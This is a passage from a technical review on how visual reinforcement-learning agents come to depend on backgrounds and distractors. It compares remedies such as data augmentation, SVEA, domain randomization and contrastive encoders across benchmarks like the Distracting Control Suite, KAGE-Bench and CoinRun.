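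Random variation between runs is another concern. All nine filter pairs start from agents trained without filters, apparently under identical conditions, yet these groups' average success in training ranged from 0.60 to 1.00.

Cherepanov and colleagues warn that other agents may have other weaknesses. For example, when they trained PPO on images with randomly coloured blocks pasted over them, the loss from a change of ground colour rose from 62.8% to 96%. They present the order of the axes as specific to this game and this family of agents.

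### The conflict over colour

In the Distracting Control Suite, colour was the mildest of the three distractors. In *KAGE-Bench*, rotating every hue by 180 degrees reduced success by 98.8%, and removing colour reduced it by 98.0%. These results seem to conflict, but they can be reconciled.

Much of the difference comes from the size of the change, since large colour changes are harmful in the Control Suite too. In the earlier suite, the best agents lost half their return at a colour scale of 0.6. Grigsby and Qi, who drew body colours from the full range, measured a similar loss of 46%. On the five tasks in Hansen and Wang's benchmark, RAD averaged 744 on color-easy and 568 on color-hard.

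*KAGE-Bench* includes few small visual changes. It rotates hue by 180 degrees, the largest rotation possible, and sets brightness to its maximum. The filter that darkens the edges of the image has a strength of 10, although the designers wrote the code for values up to about 1. The filters also cover the whole image, while the colour distractor in the earlier suite changes only the bodies in the scene.

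The choice of measure explains another part of the difference. The cheetah's return depends on how far it runs, so the closest equivalent in the platform game is distance rather than success. The rotated hues reduced distance by 23.5%, greyscale by 12.6% and the red ground by 4%. These losses are moderate, and the success rate fell almost to zero because the threshold for success is strict.

The task and the algorithm probably matter as well, but these studies can't separate their effects. A cheetah that stumbles can keep collecting reward, whereas a platform character that wastes eleven steps has failed the whole episode. The platform agent also works from a single frame and trained with PPO without image augmentation, while the strongest Control Suite agents used SAC or QT-Opt with random crops. On identical tasks, Stone and colleagues found that their SAC agents were more robust to new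 colours than their QT-Opt agents.

The results on lighting also conflict, with a 13% loss of return in Grigsby and Qi's tests and an 80.5% loss of success in *KAGE-Bench*. The changes are again very different. Grigsby and Qi moved and dimmed the lamps within limits that kept the important parts of the scene visible, while *KAGE-Bench* overlays glowing spots on the image. Even Grigsby and Qi's gentler changes more than halved the cheetah's return, from 713 to 322.

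The suites agree much more about backgrounds. For agents trained on a single plain background, a new background was the most damaging change in the Distracting Control Suite's zero-shot test, in Grigsby and Qi's average across tasks, and in *KAGE-Bench* when measured by distance or return.

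## Why agents come to depend on the background

A new background can ruin an agent's performance even if the old one carried no useful information. Sometimes the background does carry useful information, and the agent learns to act on it.

### A background that never changes

On the original Control Suite, as Stone and colleagues point out, every change in the image comes from a change in the state of the task, so nothing penalizes an encoder for mixing the constant background into its features. A small calculation shows what follows. Suppose one feature of the encoder is

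z = w·x + v·b

where x holds the pixels that show the agent, b holds the background pixels, and w and v are weights. In training, b always equals the same background b₀, so v·b₀ is a constant that later layers can absorb. Each update moves v by some multiple of b₀, and the parts of v at right angles to b₀ keep their random starting values. A new background b₁ then shifts the feature by v·(b₁ − b₀), an arbitrary amount that the policy never met in training. If b₀ is pure black, coded as zeros, v never changes at all.

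A convolutional encoder applies the same small filters to the agent and the background, so a filter that responds to the edge of a leg may also respond to the edge of a tree. Training adjusts these shared filters, but only to distinguish the agent from the one background seen during training.

If this account is right, a new background should hurt performance whether or not it moves, and a little variety in training should help a lot. The evidence fits both predictions. Static and moving distractors hurt performance about equally in the zero-shot tests on the Distracting Control Suite, and Cherepanov and colleagues found much smaller performance drops in agents trained on pictures or several colours than in those trained on plain black.

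### A background that predicts progress

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied irrelevant pixels that carry information. Their first example is the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which an agent trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving to the right. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner and background objects such as clouds. Both are good clues to progress, because the game is deterministic, so each timer reading corresponds to a certain point in the level, and the scenery moves backwards as the character runs forwards.

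Two interventions support the maps. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the training target of 5,000 points. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. The scoreboard therefore hurt transfer, but it was probably not the main obstacle, because covering it raised test reward by only about a tenth.

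To study the effect in isolation, Song and colleagues keep the dynamics fixed and write the observation in level θ as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The function f(s) gives the part of the image that works the same way in every level, such as the character and its enemies. g_θ(s) gives the part that looks different in each level, and h combines the two into one image. Unlike the ducks by the pond in the exogenous model, g_θ depends on the task state s, so it can be a good guide to action within a single level.

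Their simplest case is the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, in which the best action is a linear function of the state, a = Ps. The agent sees two stacked vectors,

o = (W_c s, W_θ s)

The matrix W_c is the same in all levels, while W_θ is random and differs from level to level. By default, the shared part has 100 numbers and the level-specific part has 1,000. Both matrices satisfy WᵀW = I, so either part is enough to recover the state. The policy is a matrix K, with a = Ko. The only solution that is optimal across all levels is K = (PW_cᵀ, 0), which gives the level-specific part no weight. But if there is just one training level, then for any number α

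K = (αPW_cᵀ, (1 − α)PW_θᵀ)

is also optimal, because Ko = αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps. In a new level θ′, the second term turns into (1 − α)PW_θᵀW_θ′s, which scrambles the state. The training cost is identical for every α, so it gives no reason to prefer the policy that transfers.

Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent from a random start cannot remove the unwanted component. Its size is easy to calculate when the policy starts at zero and the level-specific parts of different levels never overlap (W_θᵀW_θ′ = 0). After training on n levels, gradient descent ends with a weight of n/(n + 1) on the shared part and 1/(n + 1) on each level's own part. In a new level, the policy therefore acts at half the correct strength after training on one level and at 90% after training on nine.

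*Representation Convergence* (2025) instead attributes the problem mainly to the convolutional encoders that visual agents use. These encoders can't be the whole cause, since the regulator's policy is a single matrix with no convolutions.

### Larger networks can memorize less

In the linear problem, Song and colleagues found that making the network larger shrank the generalization gap, though one might expect a larger network to pick up more irrelevant detail. Greater width had this effect, and so did extra linear layers, which don't enlarge the set of policies that the network can represent. Gradient descent apparently leads such networks to solutions with smaller weights, an effect known as implicit regularization.

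They then turned the states of simulated control tasks into artificial images, half from f and half from g_θ, and compared three convolutional networks. NatureCNN is the small network of early Atari agents, IMPALA is a deeper one with residual connections (which add a block's input to its output), and IMPALA-LARGE has more residual blocks. The larger networks generalized better. When the networks were given only the g_θ half, they could do well only by memorizing each level. On the linear regulator task, NatureCNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorize 2 but not 5, and IMPALA-LARGE couldn't memorize even 2.

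Network size alone doesn't explain these results. NatureCNN has about 600,000 parameters and IMPALA about 622,000, so the residual connections probably matter more. Song and colleagues also trained large image-classification networks on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game. Nearly all reached the maximum score of 10 in training, but their test scores ranged from 3 to 6.5, and a ResNet with 152 layers did no better than one with 50.

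### What saliency maps can and cannot show

The *Sonic* maps would have been weak evidence without the two interventions. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps and found further experimental evidence for only 3. They also tested a popular claim about *Breakout*, that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The map highlights the tunnel, but if the agent had learned to recognize tunnels, the highlight should have moved when they mirrored the brick pattern, and it didn't. Saliency maps can mislead partly because most methods blur or mask pixels to see how the output changes, which creates images that the game could never produce.

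A map can also look reassuring when the agent relies on the wrong thing. In *Pong*, the computer-controlled enemy follows the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the height of the enemy's paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent's maps highlight the ball and both paddles. That agent easily beats the enemy in the normal game but can't return the ball once the enemy is hidden.

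In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended such tests to many Atari games. They trained people and agents on 15 games and then made one change to each, usually one that should make it easier. People did better in 13 games, while IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its performance in 10. Most of these changes alter the gameplay, so the losses show reliance on shortcuts in general rather than on the background in particular.

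The study helps separate the two causes because it includes agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. Colour changes had very little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still hurt them. Removing irrelevant pixels from the input protects an agent against unfamiliar visuals, but the agent can still learn to rely on a relevant-looking object for the wrong reason.

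The clearest causal evidence about backgrounds comes from robot policies that learn by copying demonstrations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot had to take a book from a shelf. The demonstrations showed two strategies equally often, but each was more common against a different background colour. Against a white background, the policy often pulled the book out horizontally, as most of the white demonstrations did, even when another book lay on top and would fall. It succeeded in 44% of trials. The researchers traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulling against white, and success rose to 84% after they rebalanced the data. A competing method wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present but didn't cause them.

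Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded the internal activations of a robot policy, π0.5, during one task and injected them while it processed images of a different scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot repeated the movements of the first task, aimed at the same absolute positions regardless of what was in view. Two other policies did so in 52% and 57% of episodes. The experiment suggests that π0.5 can store a movement as a fixed route instead of working it out from the visible objects. It doesn't identify which part of an ordinary image triggers the route.

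### Too little variety in training

In the linear example, more training levels meant less weight on irrelevant detail. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, had already measured how many levels a real agent needs. They built CoinRun, in which a character must get past obstacles to a coin at the far end of a level, and a program generates as many levels as desired. Each agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps. The percentages of levels solved were:

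| Training levels | NatureCNN, training | NatureCNN, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, the two networks were equally bad at transfer. With 4,000, IMPALA had almost closed the gap, while NatureCNN's was still 12 points. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment on Procgen, a set of 16 such games, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels.

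These numbers are weak evidence of how many *backgrounds* an agent needs, because the levels also differ in layout and obstacles. In later tests that changed only the background, agents needed far less variety, and in *KAGE-Bench* three background pictures were enough.

Later work also showed that training on more levels does not always help. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a study by di Langosco and colleagues in which trained agents ran to the end even after the researchers had moved the coin. Thousands more levels with the coin at the end would not have discouraged this.

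Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, give a mathematical account of this problem for robot data. Large robot datasets combine smaller ones from different laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. If two equally large parts have no tasks and no camera views in common, the normalized mutual information between task and view is

4 / (C + 4)

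where C adds up the entropy, in bits, of the tasks and of the views within each part. A value of 1 means that the view reveals the task completely. With one task and one view per part, C = 0 and the value is 1. With four equally common tasks and four views per part, C = 8 and it falls to 1/3. This is a smaller improvement than it sounds, because the view still reveals which half of the data an image comes from. The formula gives a lower value only because there is now more left to find out. The link itself weakens when the two parts share some tasks or views.

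A test on a real robot supports this. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, an earlier model in the same family as π0.5, on one object filmed from one viewpoint and a second object filmed from another. When they swapped the viewpoints, the robot often went for the wrong object and succeeded in only 20% of trials. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success on the swapped tests rose to 75%.

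More variety in the training data can even increase reliance on shortcuts. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. The success rate of MiniVLA, a smaller robot policy, fell to zero on the same test because each view identified a single task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise concludes that more data reduces shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation.

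### Failing to learn and failing to transfer

The CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones, which is a failure to transfer. Distractors can also make the training task itself too hard for an agent to learn.

Zhang, Wu and Pineau gave an early demonstration in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They replaced the black backgrounds of 16 Atari games with driving videos and trained four standard algorithms. Performance dropped sharply in many games and collapsed in some. Training and testing used the same set of 840 videos, so unfamiliar scenery can't explain the result.

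A misleading correlation cannot explain why the agents came to depend on the background, because the background videos had nothing to do with progress in the game. A more likely reason is that reward is too weak a signal to teach an encoder which parts of a busy image matter, since plain SAC struggled to learn from images even with a clean background. The kind of distractor also matters. In the game *Amidar*, two of the algorithms did almost as well with random noise in the background as with plain black, but far worse with video. Noise has no moving shapes that an encoder could confuse with the game's objects.

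Zhang and colleagues also replaced the floor with videos in four MuJoCo tasks, and the scores hardly changed. To find out why, they replaced the entire image with random noise. Two algorithms, PPO and A2C, learned policies that were just as good, so the agents must have been moving in a fixed pattern without using the image.

Stone and colleagues found that training on more backgrounds can make the task harder to learn while improving transfer. The CoinRun results show the same trade-off for NatureCNN. Increasing the number of training levels from 100 to 16,000 lowered its training score by 10 points and raised its test score by 21. IMPALA's training score barely fell, so the effect of variety on training scores depends on the network.

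Varying the background also does not prevent agents from memorizing recurring game states. Cobbe and colleagues criticize adding videos behind Atari games as a superficial fix, because the agent still encounters nearly the same game states repeatedly. To show the danger, they trained agents on Procgen levels in a fixed order. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the levels came in random order.

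## Data augmentation: changing the training images

The CoinRun agents needed hundreds or thousands of generated levels to close the gap between training and test. Data augmentation adds variety without new levels by altering images the agent has already collected, while leaving the actions and rewards unchanged. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, present it as a way to reduce the experience agents need to learn a task and to improve how well they transfer. Weak augmentations, which move the picture by a few pixels, mainly reduce the experience needed, while strong augmentations, which change colours, textures or backgrounds, are meant to improve transfer.

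Both kinds rest on the same assumption. If s is the stack of images the agent sees and τ(s, ν) is the same stack after an alteration with random settings ν, then for every action a

Q(s, a) = Q(τ(s, ν), a)

An augmentation must not change how good any action is. The true Q-values are unknown before training, so whoever picks an augmentation is guessing which features of the image don't matter.

### Crops and shifts

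RAD, the simplest method, cuts a random crop from each stack of images in a training batch and trains the actor and critic as if the camera had recorded the cropped version. DrQ instead pads the edges of the image and crops it back to its original size, which shifts the picture by a few pixels. All frames in a stack shift together, which preserves the motion between them.

DrQ also averages. It makes K altered copies of the next image s′ and computes a single target from all of them:

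y = r + γ · (1/K) Σₖ V(τ(s′, νₖ))

It then fits the critic's estimates for M altered copies of the current image to this target. If the errors in the K values are independent, averaging divides their variance by K. Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the standard deviation of the targets on a task where the walker has to run. It was 0.321 for RAD and 0.225 for DrQ with K = M = 2. But a variant with two copies of the current image and only one of the next had a standard deviation of 0.234, so averaging the targets added little on this task. DrQ-v2 drops the averaging and replaces SAC with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm whose policy outputs a single action instead of a probability distribution.

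Small shifts and crops speed up learning, as Stone and colleagues found on clean images. They help because they turn each stored transition into many slightly different training examples, and the critic can't fit them all by memorizing exact pixel patterns.

Shifts do much less for backgrounds, because a plain wall looks the same after moving four pixels to the left. In the linear feature z = w·x + v·b from the previous section, a shift hardly changes the background term v·b, so training on shifted images still does not push v toward zero. This helps explain why RAD's walker did so badly on video-hard.

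### New colours, borrowed photographs and missing detail

**Random convolution** passes the image through one layer of filters with freshly drawn random weights. If x(p) holds the red, green and blue values at pixel p, the new values are

x̃(p) = Σ_d W_d x(p + d)

where d runs over the pixel and its neighbours and each W_d is a random 3 × 3 matrix that mixes the three colours. The weights are the same across the whole image. Two surfaces of the same colour therefore still match after the change, and outlines stay roughly where they were. An agent trained on such images learns to rely on shape instead of particular colours. It doesn't learn to ignore new objects, because the filters never add any.

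**Random overlay**, which Hansen and Wang introduced, blends the image with an unrelated picture:

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x_other

The agent now has to find the walker's legs among edges from, say, a street or a forest. The blend covers the whole image, so it also makes the legs fainter.

**Spectrum random masking** (SRM) works on frequencies instead of pixels. It uses a Fourier transform to split the image into low frequencies, which capture broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies, which capture sharp edges and textures. It then removes a random part of them and converts the rest back into an image, so the agent learns not to depend on any single level of detail. Huang, Peng and colleagues, in *Spectrum Random Masking for Generalization in Image-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that control tasks, unlike most vision tasks, do not always tolerate spatial changes to the image.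 Masking frequencies avoids this problem by leaving objects in place.

### Why strong augmentation upsets Q-learning

The obvious approach is to keep the recipe of RAD or DrQ and replace the small shifts with random convolution or overlay. This often slows learning badly and can make it diverge. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, by Hansen, Su and Wang, traces the trouble to the way Q-learning produces its own training targets:

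1. The program draws a transition from the replay buffer and alters both the current image and the next one, each with its own random settings.
2. The slowly updated copy of the critic estimates the value of the altered next image. It has not yet learned that the alteration is irrelevant, so its estimate depends on the random settings.
3. The actor also sees the altered next image when it proposes the next action. It may propose a bad one, which adds a second error to the estimate.
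4. The critic moves towards this target. When the same transition comes up again, the settings are different, and so is the target.
5. The critic's errors pass into its slow copy, which computes the next round of targets.

Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the next state is worth 60. The correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4. If the critic values the next state at 50 when a forest covers the image and at 66 when a beach does, the same transition produces targets of 50.5 and 66.3. An image classifier does not have this problem, because recolouring a picture of a cat does not change its label.

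Hansen, Su and Wang describe a second problem, which they call over-regularization. Learning a task from images is already hard, and heavily altering the images makes it harder. If the critic can't fit the altered images, its large errors on them dominate its updates and make its estimates for clean images worse too.

Their experiments with a simulated robot arm show the result. The percentages are success rates in the original scene and in 25 scenes with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions:

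| Agent | Reach, original | Reach, changed | Push, original | Push, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 100 | 60 | 76 | 26 |
| DrQ + random convolution | 59 | 77 | 13 | 12 |
| SVEA + random convolution | 100 | 89 | 72 | 48 |

On the reaching task, DrQ with random convolution did better in unfamiliar scenes than in its training scene. Hansen, Su and Wang suspect this is because all its updates used recoloured images, which would make the original scene unfamiliar too. It barely learned the harder pushing task.

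### SVEA: clean targets for altered images

SVEA (stabilized Q-value estimation under augmentation) is Hansen, Su and Wang's remedy. It computes each target from the unaltered next image:

y = r + γ Q_slow(s′, a′)

where Q_slow is the slowly updated copy of the critic and the actor chooses a′ from the same unaltered image. The critic then fits this target twice, once from the clean current image and once from an altered copy:

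L = α (Q(s, a) − y)² + β (Q(τ(s, ν), a) − y)²

Most of the experiments use α = β = 0.5. The first term keeps the critic accurate on clean images, and the second trains it to give the altered image the same value. In the example above, the target is now 60.4 whichever picture covers the current image.

The actor trains only on clean images. It can still cope with new visuals because it shares the critic's encoder, which has learned to produce similar vectors for clean and altered images. Even the clean images have DrQ's small random shifts, which SVEA applies to every image.

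To test stability, Hansen, Su and Wang trained SVEA and DrQ with six augmentations on five Control Suite tasks. SVEA needed less experience to learn than DrQ in 27 of the 30 combinations. DrQ could match SVEA by averaging over more augmented copies of each image, but this took about six times as much computing time.

For transfer, they used the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. The average returns over its five tasks were:

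| Agent | New colours (color-hard) | Videos (video-easy) |
|---|---|---|
| RAD | 568 | 521 |
| DrQ | 603 | 578 |
| SODA, convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA, overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA, convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA, overlay | 889 | 848 |

(SODA uses the altered images only in an additional learning task for the encoder.)

The choice of augmentation mattered more than the choice between SODA and SVEA. Random convolution worked well for new colours but much less well for videos, as expected, since its filters never add objects. It can even lower scores. On the standing task with videos, SVEA with convolution scored 795, below the 873 of DrQ, which trained with only small shifts. Overlay worked for both tests, perhaps because the borrowed pictures add new colours and shapes.

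SVEA had the best score in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and test across color-hard, video-easy and video-hard. Some of these wins were very narrow. On the cart-and-pole task with new colours, SVEA scored 837 and SODA scored 831, with standard deviations above 20 for both.

Hansen, Su and Wang also ran zero-shot tests on the Distracting Control Suite. SVEA improved transfer by 42% at low intensity, and its scores fell more slowly than DrQ's as the intensity rose. Because the tests were zero-shot, the scores aren't comparable with those from Stone and colleagues' combined benchmark.

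Strong augmentation may matter even more for other types of network. Hansen, Su and Wang replaced the convolutional encoder with a small vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. On the walking task with new colours, DrQ's score then fell from 569 to 94, while SVEA's rose from 760 to 877.

### Noisy targets or biased ones?

SVEA works, but the explanation for its success may be partly wrong. Hu and colleagues compared agents that did and did not apply random convolution when computing targets. After 500,000 steps, they found:

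| | Convolution in targets | No convolution in targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean target | 186 | 239 |
| Variance of target | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Mean squared error of target | 55 | 29 |

The variance rose, but a variance of 1.3 is a standard deviation of only about 1.1, or less than 1% of the mean. Convolution had a larger effect on accuracy, measured against the rewards the agent went on to collect. A typical target was off by about 7.4 points with convolution and 5.4 without. Hu and colleagues therefore blame bias more than noise. This gap appeared only later in training, and at 100,000 steps the targets with convolution were more accurate.

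Bias is dangerous because it accumulates, while random noise tends to average out over many updates. Suppose the critic values every altered image b points lower than its clean version, and all targets come from altered images. The error e in the clean values then satisfies

e = γ(e − b), so e = −γb / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a bias of 0.1 points grows into an error of 9.9 points. This is about 10% of the highest possible value, which is 100 if rewards are at most 1 per step.

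Hu and colleagues also found that some strong augmentations can be used in the targets. After 100,000 steps, they measured how similar the critic's internal vectors were for two altered versions of the same image, with 1 meaning that the vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.998 for blurring, 0.94 for overlay, 0.88 for random convolution and 0.66 for rotation. Using blurring and overlay in the targets didn't hurt performance. Random convolution and rotation slowed learning, but doing four updates per step instead of one helped. This suggests that the critic can learn to ignore these changes too, given enough training.

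Their own agent adds two penalties. One applies when the policy acts differently on two altered versions of an image. The other, called tangent prop, applies when the Q-value changes as the strength of the alteration changes, and pushes the derivative ∂Q(τ(s, ν), a)/∂ν towards zero. With overlay as the strong augmentation, the agents had these returns on video-hard:

| Task | SVEA | Hu and colleagues' agent |
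|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 450 | 508 |
| Walker, stand | 789 | 843 |
| Cart-and-pole, swing up | 352 | 367 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 445 | 570 |
| Finger, spin | 338 | 448 |

The new agent scored higher on all five tasks, by 15% on average. Each score comes from five seeds, with standard deviations of roughly 50 to 145 points, so the lead on any single task isn't strong evidence, but the direction was the same on every task. The table also shows how much overlay had already improved scores over RAD, which used only crops and scored 56 on the first task and 231 on the second.

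### Changing the scene before the renderer draws it

Augmentation alters a finished image without information about what it shows. Domain randomization instead changes the simulator's visual settings and re-renders the scene. Tobin and colleagues introduced the technique in 2017 to help robots trained in simulation work in the real world. An overlay fades the cheetah's legs as well as the wall behind them, whereas a simulator can replace the wall and leave the legs unchanged.

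Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2022), in *Domain invariant Q-learning for model-free robust continuous control under visual distractions*, use this in an agent called DIQL. At each moment, the simulator draws the same state twice, once cleanly and once with a moving camera, new colours and a video background. There are two versions of the current image and two of the next, which makes four possible pairs and four squared errors L₁₁, L₁₂, L₂₁ and L₂₂. DIQL minimizes

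Σ L_ij + β Var(L_ij)

The variance term penalizes a critic that is accurate for some pairs and inaccurate for others. Without it, the critic could reduce the sum by doing very well on clean images while still doing badly on images with distractors.

Dupuis and colleagues trained with distractors from the easy level of the Distracting Control Suite and tested on five levels of difficulty, using background videos the agent had not seen. DIQL clearly beat plain SAC trained on distracted images. A simpler agent that only averaged its losses over the clean and distracted versions of each image did no better than SAC, so training on both versions was not enough by itself.

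Half of DIQL's targets come from distracted images, which SVEA's rule forbids, but the agent still learned well. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that altered targets are not always harmful. Dupuis and colleagues did keep one of the two images clean to reduce the variance.

Domain randomization requires control over the renderer, which is impossible with recordings from a real camera. The designer also has to guess which settings to vary. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) avoids this guessing in its comparison by training robot policies on data tailored to each test scenario. This helps show how much randomization can achieve at best, but someone who deploys a robot rarely knows in advance what will change.

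### Choosing where and how much to alter

Several newer methods try to protect the important parts of the image. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes an early example, TLDA, which identifies the pixels that strongly affect the network's output when changed and augments only the others. PQDA (Zhou, Wu and Tan, 2026) applies different augmentations to the foreground and the background. Its paper reports better transfer than earlier methods on Control Suite and robot manipulation tasks.

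The weakness of this approach is that the mask can be wrong. For robot control, *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026) uses overlay with a learned mask that sets the mixing weight λ separately for each patch of the image. The mask divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into only 14 by 14 patches, so one patch can contain both the edge of a cup and the table behind it. The method therefore keeps λ between 0.3 and 0.8. Even the patches that the mask marks as most important get at least 20% of the other picture, and the least important ones keep at least 30% of the original. More extreme blending can make performance worse.

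Lee and Hwang (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adaptive Augmentation for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, redraw training images with the image generator Stable Diffusion and use a saliency map to preserve the parts that matter for the task. The method adjusts how much it changes the images according to the agent's progress. On the walking task, transfer was best at an intermediate setting and fell when the changes were much larger or much smaller. Small changes add little variety, while large ones can cover what the agent needs to see. The saliency map may also be a weak point, since Atrey and colleagues found such maps misleading.

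Generated images can also help when an agent has to learn only from a fixed dataset. Güzel et al. (2025), in *Synthetic Data Is Sufficient for Zero-Shot Visual Generalization from Offline Data*, added augmented and synthetic data to such datasets. This considerably reduced the generalization gap on continuous control tasks and Procgen games without changing the learning algorithms.

Agents trained with one augmentation tend to generalize mainly to similar changes, so *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling* combines augmentations. However, different augmentations can push the network's weights in different directions during training. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a method, CG2A, designed to reduce such conflicts.

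### When the guess is wrong

An augmentation does harm if it removes a difference that the agent needs. Suppose a robot has to push a cube to a red mark and keep it away from a green one. Random convolution recolours both marks, so the agent can't tell which mark is which in an altered image. Images that look alike then require different actions, and more training cannot fix this. Hansen, Su and Wang's experiments with a robot arm did not have this problem because the scene had only one mark.

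Cherepanov and colleagues tested several remedies on eight of the hardest pairs in *KAGE-Bench*. One was the randomly coloured blocks mentioned earlier, a form of RAD called "cutout-colour", combined with PPO. The average returns in the test configurations were as follows (the best trained agents score about −10):

| Visual change | PPO | PPO + cutout-colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black background → noise | −1,979 | −304 |
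| Black background → purple | −1,489 | −261 |
| Seven shapes that look like the player | −618 | −191 |
| Four spots of light | −757 | −535 |
| Maximum brightness | −632 | −323 |
| Hue rotated by 180 degrees | −856 | −683 |
| Bright centre | −1,071 | −577 |
| Cyan ground → red | −280 | −605 |

Cutout-colour helped in seven of the eight cases, but the agents were still far from solving the task. Success rose from 6% to 34% with seven lookalike shapes, but only from 1% to 3% with rotated hues. Some of the improvement may reflect better training, since the agents with cutout-colour reached 100% success on every training configuration and the plain PPO agents did not. The two groups also ran on different code.

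The red ground is the exception, and the coloured blocks are a plausible cause. The ground was always cyan during training, and any solid area in an unfamiliar colour was a meaningless block. An agent that learned to ignore such areas may also ignore red ground.

The other remedies were RAD with random crops resized to fill the frame, CURL (a contrastive method), DrQ and SVEA. All four succeeded in only about 1% of episodes, even in the training configuration. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that these methods destroy information about position. Jumping at the right moment requires a precise estimate of the distance to the next ledge, and cropping sometimes removes the character from the image. Dupuis and colleagues had warned of this danger more generally. A stretched or partly hidden car is still recognizable as a car, but a control task may depend on the distances that such changes distort.

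The evidence for this explanation is good for RAD, because the same algorithm learned the task with coloured blocks and failed with resized crops. Resizing changes the apparent distance to a ledge, so the right moment to jump looks different in every altered image. The evidence is weaker for DrQ and SVEA, whose small shifts move the character and the ledge together and keep the distance between them the same, unless something slides out of the frame. These two agents also use a different learning algorithm from PPO, one that reuses old experience from a replay buffer. Running them on the same game without any shifts would show whether the augmentation or the algorithm was at fault.

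## Contrastive, self-supervised and pretrained encoders

SVEA changes the images an agent trains on, but its encoder still learns only from the critic's error, and therefore from reward. Self-supervised learning adds a second training signal from a task whose answers are already in the recorded experience, such as matching two crops of one image or predicting which action the agent took. Another option is to reuse an encoder already trained on a large collection of photographs.

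### CURL: matching two crops of one image

Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, combined SAC with contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give two views of the same image similar vectors and different images different ones. Each contrastive update has five steps:

1. The program draws a batch of frame stacks from the replay buffer and cuts two random crops of 84 by 84 pixels out of each one. All frames in a stack get the same crop.
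2. A "query" encoder turns the first crop into a vector q, and a "key" encoder turns the second into a vector k.
3. The program scores each query against every key in the batch by computing qᵀWk, where W is a learned matrix. The key from the same stack is the correct match, k₊.
4. It adjusts W and the query encoder to reduce a loss called InfoNCE.
5. It moves the key encoder's weights a small step towards the query encoder's.

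The loss for one query is

L = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σᵢ exp(qᵀWkᵢ) ]

where the sum covers all the keys, including the correct one. The fraction is the probability that a classifier with these scores would pick the correct match.

For example, suppose a batch has three images, W is the identity matrix and q = (2, 1). The correct key is (1, 0) and the other two are (0, 1) and (−1, 2), so the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the correct score to 4, the loss falls to 0.07. An encoder that mapped every image to the same vector would give a fraction of 1/3 and a loss of 1.10, so the loss discourages this trivial solution.

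The critic's error also trains the query encoder, and the actor and critic take its vectors as input. After 500,000 steps on six clean Control Suite tasks, CURL's average score was 846. SAC averaged 216 from images and 902 from the true state.

Cropping may account for most of CURL's fast learning, since RAD also learns quickly with crops but no contrastive loss. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, tried many self-supervised losses in CURL's framework and used an evolutionary search to find the best combination. Even that combination did not meaningfully outperform carefully designed augmentation alone.

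### What the contrastive loss keeps

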